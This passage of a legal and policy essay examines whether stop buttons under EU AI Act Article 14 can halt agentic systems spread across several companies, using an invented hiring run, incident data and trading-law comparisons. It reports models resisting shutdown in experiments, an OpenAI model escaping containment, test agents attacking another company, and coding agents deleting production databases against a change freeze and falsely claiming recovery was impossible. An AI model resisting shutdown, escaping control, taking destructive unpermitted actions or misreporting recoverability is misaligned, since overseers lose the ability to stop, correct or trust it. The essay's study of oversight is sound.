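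The reply works against the crudest evasions. An employer cannot split a rejection into ten small operations and then claim that no decision took place, or rely on a recruiter who clicks through a list. Colorado's statute already contains much of this approach in its test of material influence, so courts there have less need to stretch the law's wording.

But a broad reading finds more decisions to oversee. If omissions can count, the search that fails to retrieve an application may be a decision, and so may the duplicate check that closes a file. The run might then contain several thousand decisions instead of 1,200. The applicant is formally better protected, but the recruiters have to oversee all of these decisions with no guidance on which matter most.

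Courts also review decisions after the fact. A judge can start with one rejected applicant and use records and expert evidence to trace the result to a score or a missing page. During the run, the recruiters have a log that grows by one action every 1.2 seconds and no complaint to direct them to a particular case. The woman with 119 points may never complain, because nothing in her rejection suggests an error. Under a functional reading, she can have a right to an explanation and to human intervention, but that does not help the recruiters see during the run that her rejection came from a two-point error made twice.

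Providers could narrow this gap by stating in the instructions for use which results overseers should treat as decisive and which comparisons they should make across the whole run. Article 14 can support requiring this, since overseers must be able to detect anomalies and interpret the output correctly. The Commission has not yet asked providers to do so. Its draft guidelines on classification cover only whether a system is high-risk and leave the content of oversight to separate guidance.

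## Whether a stop command reaches the whole running system

Suppose that two hours into the hiring run, with 600 of the 1,200 applications finished, one of the recruiters notices that applicants with foreign degrees are getting very low scores and presses the stop button. The employer runs only the orchestrator. The language model, scoring model, applicant database and email service run on four other companies' machines, and whether they stop depends on what the button is connected to.

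### What point (e) asks for

Under Article 14(4)(e), overseers must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a stop button or "a similar procedure". A provider could argue from the first "or" that a means of intervening is enough, such as a control for changing the interview threshold during the run. That might satisfy the wording of point (e), but it would not satisfy the basic duty of effective oversight in paragraph 1 if no threshold could fix the fault, as with the foreign degrees.

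The words "a similar procedure" give the provider more room than a button alone would, since a procedure can have several steps. One command could pause the orchestrator, cancel scheduled emails and alert the scoring company. The wording therefore assumes that a recruiter can start a process that brings "the system" to a halt, not that an agent has a single off switch. A button that pauses only part of the system would not be enough.

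How much a stop requirement covers depends on where the system ends. If the Commission keeps its draft position that linked tools can form one high-risk system, the halt has to cover the scoring model as well as the orchestrator. A company that defines its system narrowly therefore has a smaller duty to stop it. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act tacitly assumes that AI systems "can be meaningfully bounded at deployment". That is hard to do for an agent that chooses among its tools as it runs, and the list of machines a stop has to reach may grow during the run.

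### Following the command from place to place

Perez identifies six halt sites in an agentic system: the model, the interfaces through which the agent's software uses tools, the server that runs this software, the servers that run the model, the processors inside them, and the power supply. A halt at any one of them can leave work running elsewhere. Some more invented detail makes this easier to follow. When the recruiter presses stop, three pieces of work are under way outside the employer's own machines:

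- At the scoring company, a subagent (an agent to which the orchestrator has passed part of the task) is working through a batch of fifty CVs.
- The email service is holding thirty rejections that the orchestrator scheduled for six o'clock that evening.
- On the applicant database, a nightly job that the orchestrator set up closes the files of rejected applicants.

The button most likely controls the orchestrator. Pausing it keeps new applications from entering the run, but the subagent already has its instructions and continues through its fifty CVs. The thirty rejections still go out at six, and the nightly job still closes the files. Shutting down the orchestrator's server has much the same effect, and the orchestrator may restart, because companies often use software that restarts a program when it stops unexpectedly. Perez notes that the program can also start again on a different server.

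The company behind the language model could refuse all further requests from the employer's account. The orchestrator could then no longer plan its next step or draft messages, unless its developer had set it to switch to a second supplier. But the surrounding software might still carry out instructions the model had already issued.

A halt at the model can also cut off many more users than intended. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so, as Perez recounts, it withdrew both models from everyone and did not restore worldwide access until 1 July. Blocking a single employer's account is much narrower, but it works only if the model company can tell which requests belong to the faulty run.

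Revoking credentials is probably the quickest way to stop the orchestrator from sending more email, because the email service refuses any request without a valid key, whatever the model outputs. But revocation only blocks future requests. The service accepted the thirty scheduled rejections while the key was valid, and it will normally still send them. Subagents and tools may also have their own credentials, so the employer needs a complete list of all credentials before the run starts.

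In the example, somebody can stop the thirty rejections only by cancelling them at the email service. That halt covers only one tool, so if the orchestrator is still running, it may retry the request, pick a different tool or find another route. If the applicant database can send notifications, the orchestrator might use it to contact applicants after the email service has refused its request. It is therefore safer to pause the orchestrator first and then cut off its tools. No law that Perez examined specifies the order in which to carry out a stop.

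Intervening deeper in the infrastructure does not help much. The scoring company's servers probably handle other customers' work too, so shutting them down would be out of proportion to the fault. Export rules control who may buy advanced processors, but Perez points out that they do not govern how a buyer operates them. Cutting the power stops the local machines, but it may corrupt the logs that the employer needs to find out who received what, and it leaves the thirty rejections waiting at the email service. The evaluation group METR (2026) reported that about 1,200 OpenAI test agents exchanged messages in July 2026, although they were meant to be isolated. After this incident, Perez added the channels through which agents communicate as another place to intervene.

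Stopping the hiring run completely therefore takes at least four commands: pause the orchestrator, cancel the batch at the scoring company, cancel the scheduled emails and delete the nightly job. None of these can undo messages that applicants have already read. The employer can probably issue every command except the batch cancellation itself, if its accounts have the right permissions. To cancel the batch, it needs the scoring company to offer a way to do so or, failing that, someone there to respond.

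Article 25(4) requires written agreements between the provider and its suppliers, which are meant to help the provider comply with the Act. Perez observes that the provision does not specify what these companies must do for one another when a system has to stop. His example of voluntary cooperation is the response to the Conficker worm, malicious software that spread across the internet from November 2008. Antivirus companies, domain registries and service providers worked together to contain it, but one participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". A deployer would likewise be unable to force its suppliers to respond to a stop if they had no duty to do so.

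### Escalators, process plants and railways

A means of halting a machine is only part of what a working stop needs. Perez asks four questions about any stop: what can be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence justifies stopping it, and whose knowledge counts in that decision. He then compares the answers for four kinds of machine. In condensed form they are:

| Type of stop | What can be stopped | Who may stop it | On what evidence | Whose knowledge counts |
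|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalator | The whole machine, at once | Anyone present | A visible hazard | Anyone's |
| Process plant | The process, in a set order | Qualified operators, regulators and courts | Thresholds set in advance | Trained operators' and officials' |
| Railway | A train, with effects on others | Passengers can raise the alarm; drivers and controllers check it and can also stop trains | Rulebook triggers for each role | Passengers' and professionals' |
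| Agentic AI | Separate parts, at separate sites | Developer, deployer and infrastructure operator, each for its own part | Mostly the regulated company's own judgement | Divided among developer, deployer and user |

A process plant, such as an oil refinery, holds material under heat and pressure. Cutting the power abruptly can release that material, so operators have to shut the plant down in a planned sequence, and someone needs the authority to start it. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, the state required refinery employers to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the operator in charge of the unit order one. Article 26 of the AI Act also requires overseers to have authority, but it doesn't require that other employees be able to recommend a shutdown. A clerk who answers applicants' emails might hear about the foreign degrees before either recruiter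 does, and Article 26 gives the clerk no formal way to report the problem.

On a railway, a passenger may see the danger first, but the driver has to receive the alarm and the controllers have to account for the trains behind. Responsibility for stopping the hiring run is split in a similar way, but a railway has a control room and a rulebook that gives each person a part in the stop. The five organisations in the hiring run have neither unless they create them.

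Perez distinguishes agentic AI from the other three types mainly because an agent may resist being stopped. That could happen, but the railway comparison explains most of the trouble in the hiring run without any such resistance. An email service sends the thirty rejections at six because its customer asked it to.

Point (e) partly answers Perez's first two questions by requiring a means of interruption and giving it to the assigned overseer. It leaves the other two open. Article 14 gives a recruiter who sees five strange scores no guidance on whether five are enough to justify halting a run that 1,200 people are waiting on.

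### Which laws require a stop

Perez found that seven of forty AI governance instruments contain a binding stop requirement. These requirements are of three kinds: a public authority's power to order a halt, a private party's duty to carry one out, and a duty to build in the ability to halt. Only three of the seven instruments provide for halting an AI system while it runs. They are the EU's AI Act, Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence and Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization.

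The other four mostly target a service or its use. California, for example, requires the provider of an AI content generator to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of discovering that the customer has disabled the labels marking its content as AI-made. The generator keeps running for everyone else. Two Chinese measures let regulators suspend a service.

The figure of seven in forty makes these requirements look somewhat rarer than they are. Thirteen of the forty are US state laws on companion chatbots that address much the same problem, and counting them as one would make it seven in twenty-eight. About a dozen others, such as company policies and technical standards, are voluntary, so they could hardly contain a binding duty. Perez also left out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as the Texas transport code, which lets the state suspend the authorisation of an unsafe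 automated vehicle. These points do less to explain the figure of three, which means that few lawmakers anywhere have written a rule about halting an AI system while it runs.

The three laws differ considerably:

| | EU AI Act | Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who halts a running system | The overseer, deployer or provider | Whoever develops, uses or provides it, at the request of a central government agency | The developer or provider, on its own initiative or when a state agency requires it |
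| What triggers the halt | For the deployer, reason to think that use as instructed may present a risk | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies | A serious incident |
| Duty to build in a stop | Yes, on the provider | No; a minister may recommend it | Not expressly |

The AI Act is the only one of the three that requires systems to be designed with a stop function, but it gives public authorities no power to use that function. If a national authority finds that a system presents a risk, it can require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall the system, and recall includes disabling its use. But the operator may have up to fifteen working days to comply, while the hiring run lasts four hours. The Act otherwise relies on the deployer to suspend its own use of the system, and on notifications among deployer, provider and authority. Perez points out that nobody has to confirm that the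 system has stopped.

Under Article 60 of the Korean law, the head of any central administrative agency can ask a company to activate an "emergency shutdown", and the company must comply unless it has good cause not to. The EU has no such public power over a running system. But the Korean minister for science can only recommend, not require, that companies prepare for such a shutdown. An agency could therefore request a shutdown from a company that never built the mechanism for it, and the company might well argue that this is good cause. Perez doubts that the power could work in a real emergency, because it is spread across the whole central government and no institution is dedicated to using it.

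Korea's newer Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, does not fix this. The minister can order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation. The Act mentions emergency shutdown only once, in a provision that funds research into how to implement such a shutdown.

Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, comes closest to assigning everyone a part. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, deployers and users must report the incident and help, and state agencies can require a suspension if necessary. For systems that were already running when the law took effect, a transitional rule also lets the authority request suspension before any incident, when it determines that they pose a risk of serious harm. Oddly, the authority has to wait for an incident before it can act on a newer system.

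The EU rules handle the recruiter's discovery best. She can interrupt the run, and the employer must suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. Korea's emergency shutdown would not be available, because low scores for foreign degrees do not threaten anyone's life or body. In Vietnam, the outcome would depend on whether a few hundred unfair rejections count as a serious incident.

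Yet none of the three laws would ensure that the halt reaches the subagent at the scoring company. No instrument in Perez's survey provides for a halt at several sites at once, and none in force covers the servers, processors or power supply that a deployment runs on. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would at least name several measures, including stopping a model's output, ending access to it and shutting the system down, but it does not specify an order for them either.

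### What happened when AI systems caused harm

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms, to find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. His version contained 1,480 incidents from 2003 to 2026. He set aside 80 to develop his coding rules and removed another 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently coded each incident from reports. They recorded what, if anything, stopped the system and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez fixed the coding rules in advance. Where the models disagreed, he either decided the case himself or applied rules he had registered publicly before using them on the full set.

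In 972 incidents, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system. Of the 241 stops, only 32 came from a technical cut-off inside the system. Companies withdrew their own products in 76 cases, as Microsoft did with its chatbot Tay in 2016. Regulators ordered 58 stops, courts ordered 41, and the remaining 34 came from platforms or cloud companies cutting the system off.

The 80% figure shows that interruption was the exception among publicly reported harms, but it doesn't measure how often stop buttons fail. Perez did not count a company's withdrawal of a system after the harm was complete as a stop, so a fatal car crash that lasted a second appears as an incident without a stop. People also rarely report a harm that somebody quietly prevented.

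More useful for Article 14 is what was missing. Perez did not find a single incident in which a stop would have been impossible in principle. In 340 of the 972 cases without a stop, somebody had a means of stopping the system and did not use it. In the other 632 a stop was possible but absent, and he recorded whether the missing element was legal authority or technology:

| Incidents in which a stop was possible but absent | Number | Legal authority missing | Technology missing |
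|---|---|---|---|
| All | 632 | 80% | 20% |
| Economic harm | 139 | 92% | 8% |
| Societal harm | 143 | 90% | 10% |
| Informational harm | 286 | 83% | 17% |
| Physical harm | 64 | 20% | 80% |
| Non-agentic systems | 538 | 87% | 13% |
| Systems that assist a human decision | 59 | 58% | 42% |
| Agentic systems | 35 | 14% | 86% |

The overall figure of 80% depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez instructed the models to treat harms from AI-generated content spread through platforms, such as deepfakes, as legal gaps, because the main problem for victims was that nobody had a duty to remove the content. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases of missing authority. If all 249 counted as technical gaps instead, the legal share would fall to about 41%. That is an extreme assumption, since platforms can usually take a video down once they know about it. But with so many cases coded under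 this rule, the finding is largely about deepfakes rather than running agents that somebody has failed to halt.

The last row of the table matters most for agents, but it rests on few cases. The technology was missing in 30 of the 35 incidents. Of those 30, 15 involved vehicles, 8 involved robots, and only 6 involved software agents. Perez's definition of an agentic system includes self-driving cars, where the problem is braking in time rather than reaching a subagent on another company's server.

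Perez also found that stops were more common for more autonomous systems. The share stopped was 18% for non-agentic systems, 23% for those that assist a human decision and 32% for agentic ones, and the pattern remained when he controlled for the type of harm. This seems to conflict with the idea that agents are harder to stop. Licensing is one possible explanation, because many of the agentic systems were vehicles and regulators could suspend their permits, as California did with the driverless-car company Pony.ai in 2021. Regulators have no such permit to suspend for a hiring agent. Perez leaves open whether institutions are more wary of autonomous machines or whether those machines are more dangerous.

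In his figures, 82 of the 120 agentic incidents ended without a stop. The technology or authority to stop was missing in 35 of these, which implies that a stop was available but unused in the other 47, a point he does not emphasise. If so, providing a stop button would have solved less than half of the problem. The split between 35 and 47 is uncertain, because the two models differed most on whether a stop was absent or unused.

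The coding has other weaknesses. The models agreed on what stopped the system in about 80% of incidents, but on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60%. They were even less reliable in judging how autonomous a system was, and the finding about autonomy depends on that judgment. When Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which both models had agreed, he changed five. The difference between physical and other harms is large enough to remain despite many such errors, but the difference between stop rates of 18% and 32% is less certain.

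### Whether the agent obeys the command

So far, the agent has responded to the halt only by continuing work it already had. Perez also reviews experiments in which models interfered with attempts to shut them down. The rates vary widely with the setting. In one study, some models interfered in up to 97% of runs, but the situations were artificial and the models were mostly from 2025. On a benchmark of realistic, benign scenarios, the rate of resistance to shutdown was about 16%, among the less frequent of the failures covered. Nobody has measured how often this happens in ordinary use.

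Perez classified only two cases in the incident record as a system resisting a stop. In one, a robotaxi drove away from a police officer in San Francisco in 2022, though it is doubtful that the car was resisting strategically. In the other, the chatbot Grok kept inserting the same political topic into unrelated answers in 2025, despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

An agent may also obey a stop command from the wrong person. In another study that Perez describes, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger it mistook for its owner told it to. In the hiring run, an applicant who could halt the orchestrator by sending it a convincing message would have a power that Article 14 reserves for the recruiters. The system therefore needs to check who is giving the order, and it should not leave that check to the model's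 judgement.

Perez concludes from the experiments that instructions and training cannot reliably enforce a stop, and that the controls have to be somewhere the agent cannot alter them. Recital 73 of the AI Act already refers to constraints that the system itself cannot override. Instructing the orchestrator to stop when asked would not be such a constraint.

### Halting the software around the model

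A model acts only through the ordinary software around it, so its refusal to stop has no effect if that software no longer sends its requests anywhere. Perez accepts this argument, which is a good reply to much of the worry about disobedient agents. Closing an account, revoking a credential or cutting a connection will stop the program around the model, whatever the model produces, as long as the agent cannot access those controls.

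OpenAI has built a system of this kind for its own research. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, covers the company's safeguards from training to public release, including restricted environments for models in training and monitoring of their behaviour. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the stopping mechanism, a central system connected to every job in which a model produces output on the company's research infrastructure. The system halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system itself goes down, model output stops too.

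In the hiring example, 35 seconds is enough for about 29 actions, or three applicants. Most regulators would surely accept that delay. The 35-second figure shows that a stop command can reach a very large number of agents quickly, so a provider that calls this technically impossible is probably wrong, at least for the parts it runs itself.

But the 35 seconds start when somebody decides to intervene, and much can go wrong before or after that decision. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model got out of a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.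 At the speed of the hiring run, that is enough time for another 750 applicants. The incident shows that one of the best-equipped AI companies had a stop that did not work when it was needed, even though a human had seen the alert. It is not evidence that the new Control Room system fails, because OpenAI described that system about two months later.

Attackers can also target a software stop. In 2017, investigators found malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant designed to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state. Perez notes that they discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. The attack is a reason to protect and test such controls, but it doesn't show that they can't work.

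The more serious limit on the reply is ownership. Control Room covers OpenAI's own research infrastructure, where the company runs the models, the machines and the software between them. The employer in the hiring example controls far less. It could and should block everything that leaves the orchestrator, but it has no comparable control over the subagent. Blocking would also come too late for the thirty rejections, which left the orchestrator long before anyone pressed the button.

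So point (e)'s assumption that a stop can reach the whole system is reasonable for an agent that one company runs from end to end. For an agent spread across several companies, it holds only if the provider has already listed every place where work may be running and got the supplier at each one to agree to stop on request. A regulator could check this by pressing the stop button in the middle of a trial run, then asking all five organisations for a record of every action their machines carried out afterwards.

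## Whether a stopped system is safe and its actions can be undone

Suppose the stop works perfectly. Twenty minutes into the hiring run, one of the recruiters sees that the orchestrator has inverted the interview threshold, so that it invites applicants with low scores and rejects those with high ones. She presses the button, and all work stops at all five organisations. At five applicants a minute, the system has already emailed 100 people, sending 60 invitations and 40 rejections, all of them wrong. The stop protects the other 1,100 applicants, but it doesn't recall the emails already sent.

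The AI Act does not define "safe state" in Article 14(4)(e), which concerns the condition of the system once it has stopped. It also does not define what it means to "reverse" an output in point (d), which concerns what the system has already done.

### Cutting the power or winding down

A machine is in a safe state if it causes no further harm after stopping. Usually that means standstill, but stopping abruptly can be dangerous. Perez points to IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, which distinguishes cutting the power immediately (stop category 0) from bringing the machine to a controlled stop and then cutting the power (stop category 1). An immediate cut is usually safe for a conveyor belt, but a scrapyard crane holding a car with an electromagnet would drop it, so the operator has to lower the car first.

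Abruptly stopping a process plant is also dangerous if it cuts off the cooling that keeps a reaction under control, so engineers define the plant's safe state in advance. They install a safety instrumented system, a set of sensors, logic and valves that brings the plant to that state when a measurement crosses a threshold. Plants are often designed so that losing power also moves them towards safety. For example, a spring closes a valve that electricity was holding open.

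A plant's safe state is therefore specific enough to write down and test. Article 14 does not expressly require the provider of a hiring agent to write down anything similar, and none of the forty instruments in Perez's survey fully specifies what a stop must preserve or when the system may start again. Engineers who design agents to accept shutdown also tend to leave this problem to others. Perez describes one such design that relies on the surrounding software and machines to bring the agent to a safe stop.

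### Half-finished work

A halt can interrupt the orchestrator partway through the ten actions it performs on each application, so the obvious safe state for the hiring run, in which no more messages go out, can still leave an application half processed. If the halt comes while the orchestrator is drafting or sending the applicant's message, the database already lists her as rejected, but she may have heard nothing. If it comes while the orchestrator is closing the file, she has her message but her application looks unfinished, so a restarted orchestrator may process it again and write to her twice. If the orchestrator handles one application at a time and spends 1.2 seconds on each action, a halt at a random moment would leave the database inconsistent with the applicant's inbox about three times in ten.

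A recruiter can sort out one such applicant by hand. If the orchestrator moves applications forward in batches of fifty, she may have to find and sort out fifty.

Database transactions are a partial remedy. A transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none does, so a power cut partway through leaves the old record intact. However, the email service belongs to another company and is outside the database's transactions, so the database can restore an applicant's old status but cannot withdraw the message about it. Databases also lock a record while a program is changing it. If the orchestrator halts while holding locks, recruiters may be unable to correct the locked records until the locks expire or an administrator clears them.

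The equivalent of a controlled stop would be to let the orchestrator finish its current application before cutting off its credentials. But with an inverted threshold, finishing means sending one more wrong message. It would be safer to halt the model at once and have ordinary software with fixed rules cancel scheduled emails, release locks and list every unfinished application. A provider could build this, which would give the hiring run a safe state.

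Other organisations may still be acting on the results. Suppose a recruitment agency's software reads rejections from the applicant database and offers the rejected candidates to its other clients. The agency is not one of the five organisations that stopped, so it keeps placing the 40 people the employer actually wanted. Point (e) probably doesn't cover this, because it refers to a safe state of "the system" and the agency's software is a different system, though that distinction would matter little to an applicant.

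For some agents, stopping is itself harmful. If a trading agent halts after buying shares but before making the trade meant to protect against a fall in their price, its owner is left exposed. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent that allocates electricity has taken a country's desalination plants offline. Halting the agent doesn't restart the plants, which need days to recover, and people have no other drinking water in the meantime. A safe state for these agents requires somebody to take over the task, and a provider that supplies only a stop button hasn't arranged for that.

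### What can be undone, and who pays

An output can remain easy to change long after its consequences have become permanent. In the hiring run, the recruiter can change the 40 rejections to invitations in the database within a few minutes. This reverses the system's outputs, as point (d) envisages, but 40 well-qualified people still believe that the employer has turned them down.

What the employer can do about the consequences depends on the action. It can undo some actions completely. For others, it can only compensate by taking a further action that makes up for part of the harm, and for a few it can do neither:

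| Action by the agent | What the employer can do afterwards | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Marks an applicant as rejected in the database | Undo it by restoring the old entry | The employer, in a few seconds of work |
| Schedules an email for six o'clock | Undo it by cancelling before six | The employer, in a few seconds of work |
| Sends a wrong rejection | Compensate with an apology and an invitation | The employer, and the applicant until the correction arrives |
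| Sends a wrong invitation | Compensate by holding the interview anyway, or by withdrawing it and paying expenses | The employer |
| Rejects someone who then accepts a worse job | Neither, if she is now bound to the other employer | The applicant |
| Emails one applicant's health details to another | Neither, since the recipient has read them | The applicant whose details they are |

The employer's choice of remedy can also shift the cost from the employer to the applicants. Holding all 60 unwarranted interviews at half an hour each would take 30 hours of staff time. Withdrawing the invitations without compensation would be cheaper for the employer, but applicants who had booked a train or a day off would lose money. Article 14 does not specify which remedy the employer should choose.

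Compensating for an agent's action often requires the other party's cooperation. According to Nannini and colleagues, customer-service agents already process refunds and finance agents trigger payments. A company that pays the wrong supplier has to ask for its money back. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how Anthropic's shop agent, running a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, gave away a PlayStation 5, ordered live fish and lost more than $1,000. Switching off the agent would not have undone the gift or the order, though its owners could have asked for the console back and tried to resell the fish.

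Actions also become harder to undo over time. A rejected job applicant who receives a correction within ten minutes is left with only some confusion, but after a month she may have taken another job. Email services with an "undo send" button usually hold the message for a few seconds before sending it, so the user cancels a message that has not yet been sent.

### Three deleted databases

In three well-documented cases, owners recovered their deleted data, even though deletion seems like the clearest example of an action that nobody can undo. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs the software community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from Replit. The agent deleted his live database, which held real records, at a time when he had forbidden changes. When he asked about recovery, the agent replied that a rollback to an earlier version would not work, Fortune (2025) reported.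 In posts that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin added that the agent had said a rollback was impossible and every version of the database was destroyed. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

The Stack found that Replit's own guide listed database changes among the things a rollback reverts, so the guide would have been a better source than the agent. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and offered a refund, according to SFist (2025). The company also began separating development databases from production ones.

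In April 2026 another coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies. Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the data, gives its version of events in Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem when it found an access token on the user's machine. The token gave access to the whole account, and the agent used it to delete the storage volume that held the database.

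In a later explanation quoted by Information Age, the agent called deleting a volume "the most destructive, irreversible action possible". PocketOS had reason to fear that this was right, because its recent backups were on the same volume and the newest copy it could still use was three months old. Railway's first messages also suggested that the data was lost, but Tom's Hardware reported that Railway restored it days later, apparently in full.

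The two agents were wrong for different reasons. Replit's agent contradicted the company's documentation. The PocketOS agent's account matched Railway's documentation, which described deletions through the API, the interface that programs use, as permanent. A Railway employee told another customer the same thing in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026). But Railway also kept disaster backups at another site. An overseer who believed either agent might have given up on data that still existed.

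Railway's rules also show that an action a person can undo can be permanent when an agent takes it. Someone who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both. A provider that describes deletion as reversible in its instructions for use therefore needs to check how its agent deletes data, because the agent may not use the interface that the overseer sees.

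The third deletion followed a successful stop. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Alexey Grigorev describes using the agent Claude Code in February 2026 to set up a website with Terraform, a tool that builds and removes cloud infrastructure. Terraform relies on a file that lists what it has already built. Grigorev had left this file on his old computer, so Terraform started building everything again. He noticed and cancelled the command, but it had already created some duplicates.

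Grigorev told the agent to remove only the duplicates, and meanwhile he copied over an archive containing the old file. The agent loaded that file and proposed a command that would destroy everything Terraform had built, saying this would be "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev let it run. Because the old file listed his live course platform, the command destroyed that platform's database, network and servers, along with the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a copy that he could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. Grigorev blames himself for relying too much on the agent. He had stopped the first command in time, but the cleanup afterwards caused the damage.

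These recoveries are weak evidence of how often deleted data comes back, because nobody counts the losses that owners never publicise. Perez cites a survey of agent security that found many deployed agents still lack rollback and similar safeguards. Even a full recovery does not undo the disruption while the data was missing. Grigorev's students had no course platform for a day, and car rental firms were missing three months of bookings until Railway restored the data.

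### What a stop covers in algorithmic trading

Long before AI agents existed, financial regulators dealt with automated systems that act faster than people, and their rules are more exact about what a stop can do. An order is an offer to buy or sell, which a trading firm can withdraw until somebody accepts it. Once the order executes, the firm has a trade with another party and can't cancel it alone.

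Article 12 of the EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires investment firms to have a "kill functionality". In an emergency, a firm must be able to immediately withdraw any or all of its "unexecuted orders" from any venue where it trades. It must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, trading desk or client is responsible for each order. The word "unexecuted" defines exactly where the stop's effect ends, which Article 14 of the AI Act fails to do.

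The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) explained in *Kill functionality* (2017) that firms can meet this requirement with a combination of switches and procedures instead of a single button. However, one decision must be enough to withdraw all orders, or any subset of them, immediately. ESMA also mentions gradual procedures to limit the risk of disorderly markets, and these resemble the controlled stop in industry.

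Stopping a system late can be costly, as it was for the American broker Knight Capital. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order against the firm, a technician failed to copy new software to one of eight servers before trading began on 1 August 2012. That server still held an old program, unused since 2003, and the new software reused the setting that had once switched that program on. The old program had also lost the function that stopped it once a customer's order was filled, so it sent millions of orders to the market for 212 customer orders.

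Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the program. By then the firm had made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving more than 397 million shares. It was left holding about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. Knight lost more than $460 million on these positions. If it had disconnected after five minutes and the trades had come at an even pace, its positions would have been about a ninth as large.

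Knight's systems sent 97 automated emails about the error before the market opened, but the firm had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. The faulty server stayed connected while technicians looked for the cause. Like Grigorev, they then made the problem worse while trying to fix it. They removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old program on those servers too. The SEC found that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

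Disconnecting the system ended the trading but left Knight with the positions. Knight had to close them with opposite trades at market prices, which compensated for the original trades rather than reversing them. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%, so some other investors got worse prices and some got better ones. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

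A kill function for the hiring run would let the employer cancel every unsent message at every email service with one decision, including the thirty rejections scheduled for six o'clock in the earlier example. In trading, the venue must also be able to cancel a firm's unexecuted orders at the firm's request if the firm technically can't do so itself. This duty is in Article 18 of the FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*, the copy of another EU regulation in the UK financial regulator's handbook. The AI Act places no such duty on an email service. Article 18 also provides for venues to cancel completed trades when their own systems malfunction, but its listed grounds for doing so don't include a fault in a trading firm's algorithm, like Knight's.

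However, a kill function would undo very little of the first twenty minutes of the hiring run. The orchestrator sends each message as soon as it has drafted it, so a stop would prevent at most one message from going out, apart from any scheduled for later. Because stopping a system does not recall what it has already sent, financial regulators also require checks before an order leaves the firm. These pre-trade controls are among the main subjects of a supervisory briefing that ESMA (2026) published in February. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted trades accumulated, but had not connected it to anything that could block an order.

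## Whether a person has time to intervene

Checks made before an order leaves a trading firm work however slowly the staff react, but a stop button depends on someone pressing it in time. A recruiter watching the hiring run can prevent the effect of a fault only if this condition holds:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time for the halt to take effect < reaction window

The window closes once nobody can prevent the fault's effect. If the four delays together last longer than the window, the overseer can't override or interrupt the system in time to prevent that harm, even if the stop button works perfectly.

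### Four delays and a window

The recruiter in the earlier example stopped the run after twenty minutes and 100 wrong messages. Suppose she took twelve minutes to notice a rejection that looked wrong, six to establish that the threshold was inverted, and one and a half to decide to halt the run, which then took half a minute to stop. At five applicants a minute, 60 of the messages would have gone out before she noticed anything wrong and only two or three while the run was stopping, so an employer that can afford only one improvement should choose a better alarm over a faster stop button.

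The time to intervene is much shorter for any one applicant. If the orchestrator handles one application at a time, a suspicious CV score arrives at the end of the fourth action, and the orchestrator starts sending the message 4.8 seconds later. Nobody can notice the score, understand it and stop the message in that time. The condition therefore fails for each applicant whose case is already under way, but holds for those further back in the queue. The provider then has to rely on the word "minimise" in Article 14(2).

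All four delays get longer when agents call other agents. The first sign of trouble may appear where the overseer isn't watching. In July 2026, 700 of OpenAI's test agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez recounts that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

Understanding the fault takes longer too. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, points out that no single log captures the whole chain of reasoning when several agents share a task. A recruiter who sees a CV score of 31 has to find out whether the error arose in the text extraction, the scoring or the handover between them, and the scoring company has some of the information needed to do that.

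Deciding whether to halt a system is harder when the halt disrupts other people's work. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) notes that people tend to avoid emergency stops and let the process run, because restarting is slow and expensive. It proposes a button that only pauses the system, which then resumes on request or after a preset time. Such a pause would make the decision easier, but automatic resumption would be a mistake in the hiring run, because the rejections would start again while the recruiter was still investigating.

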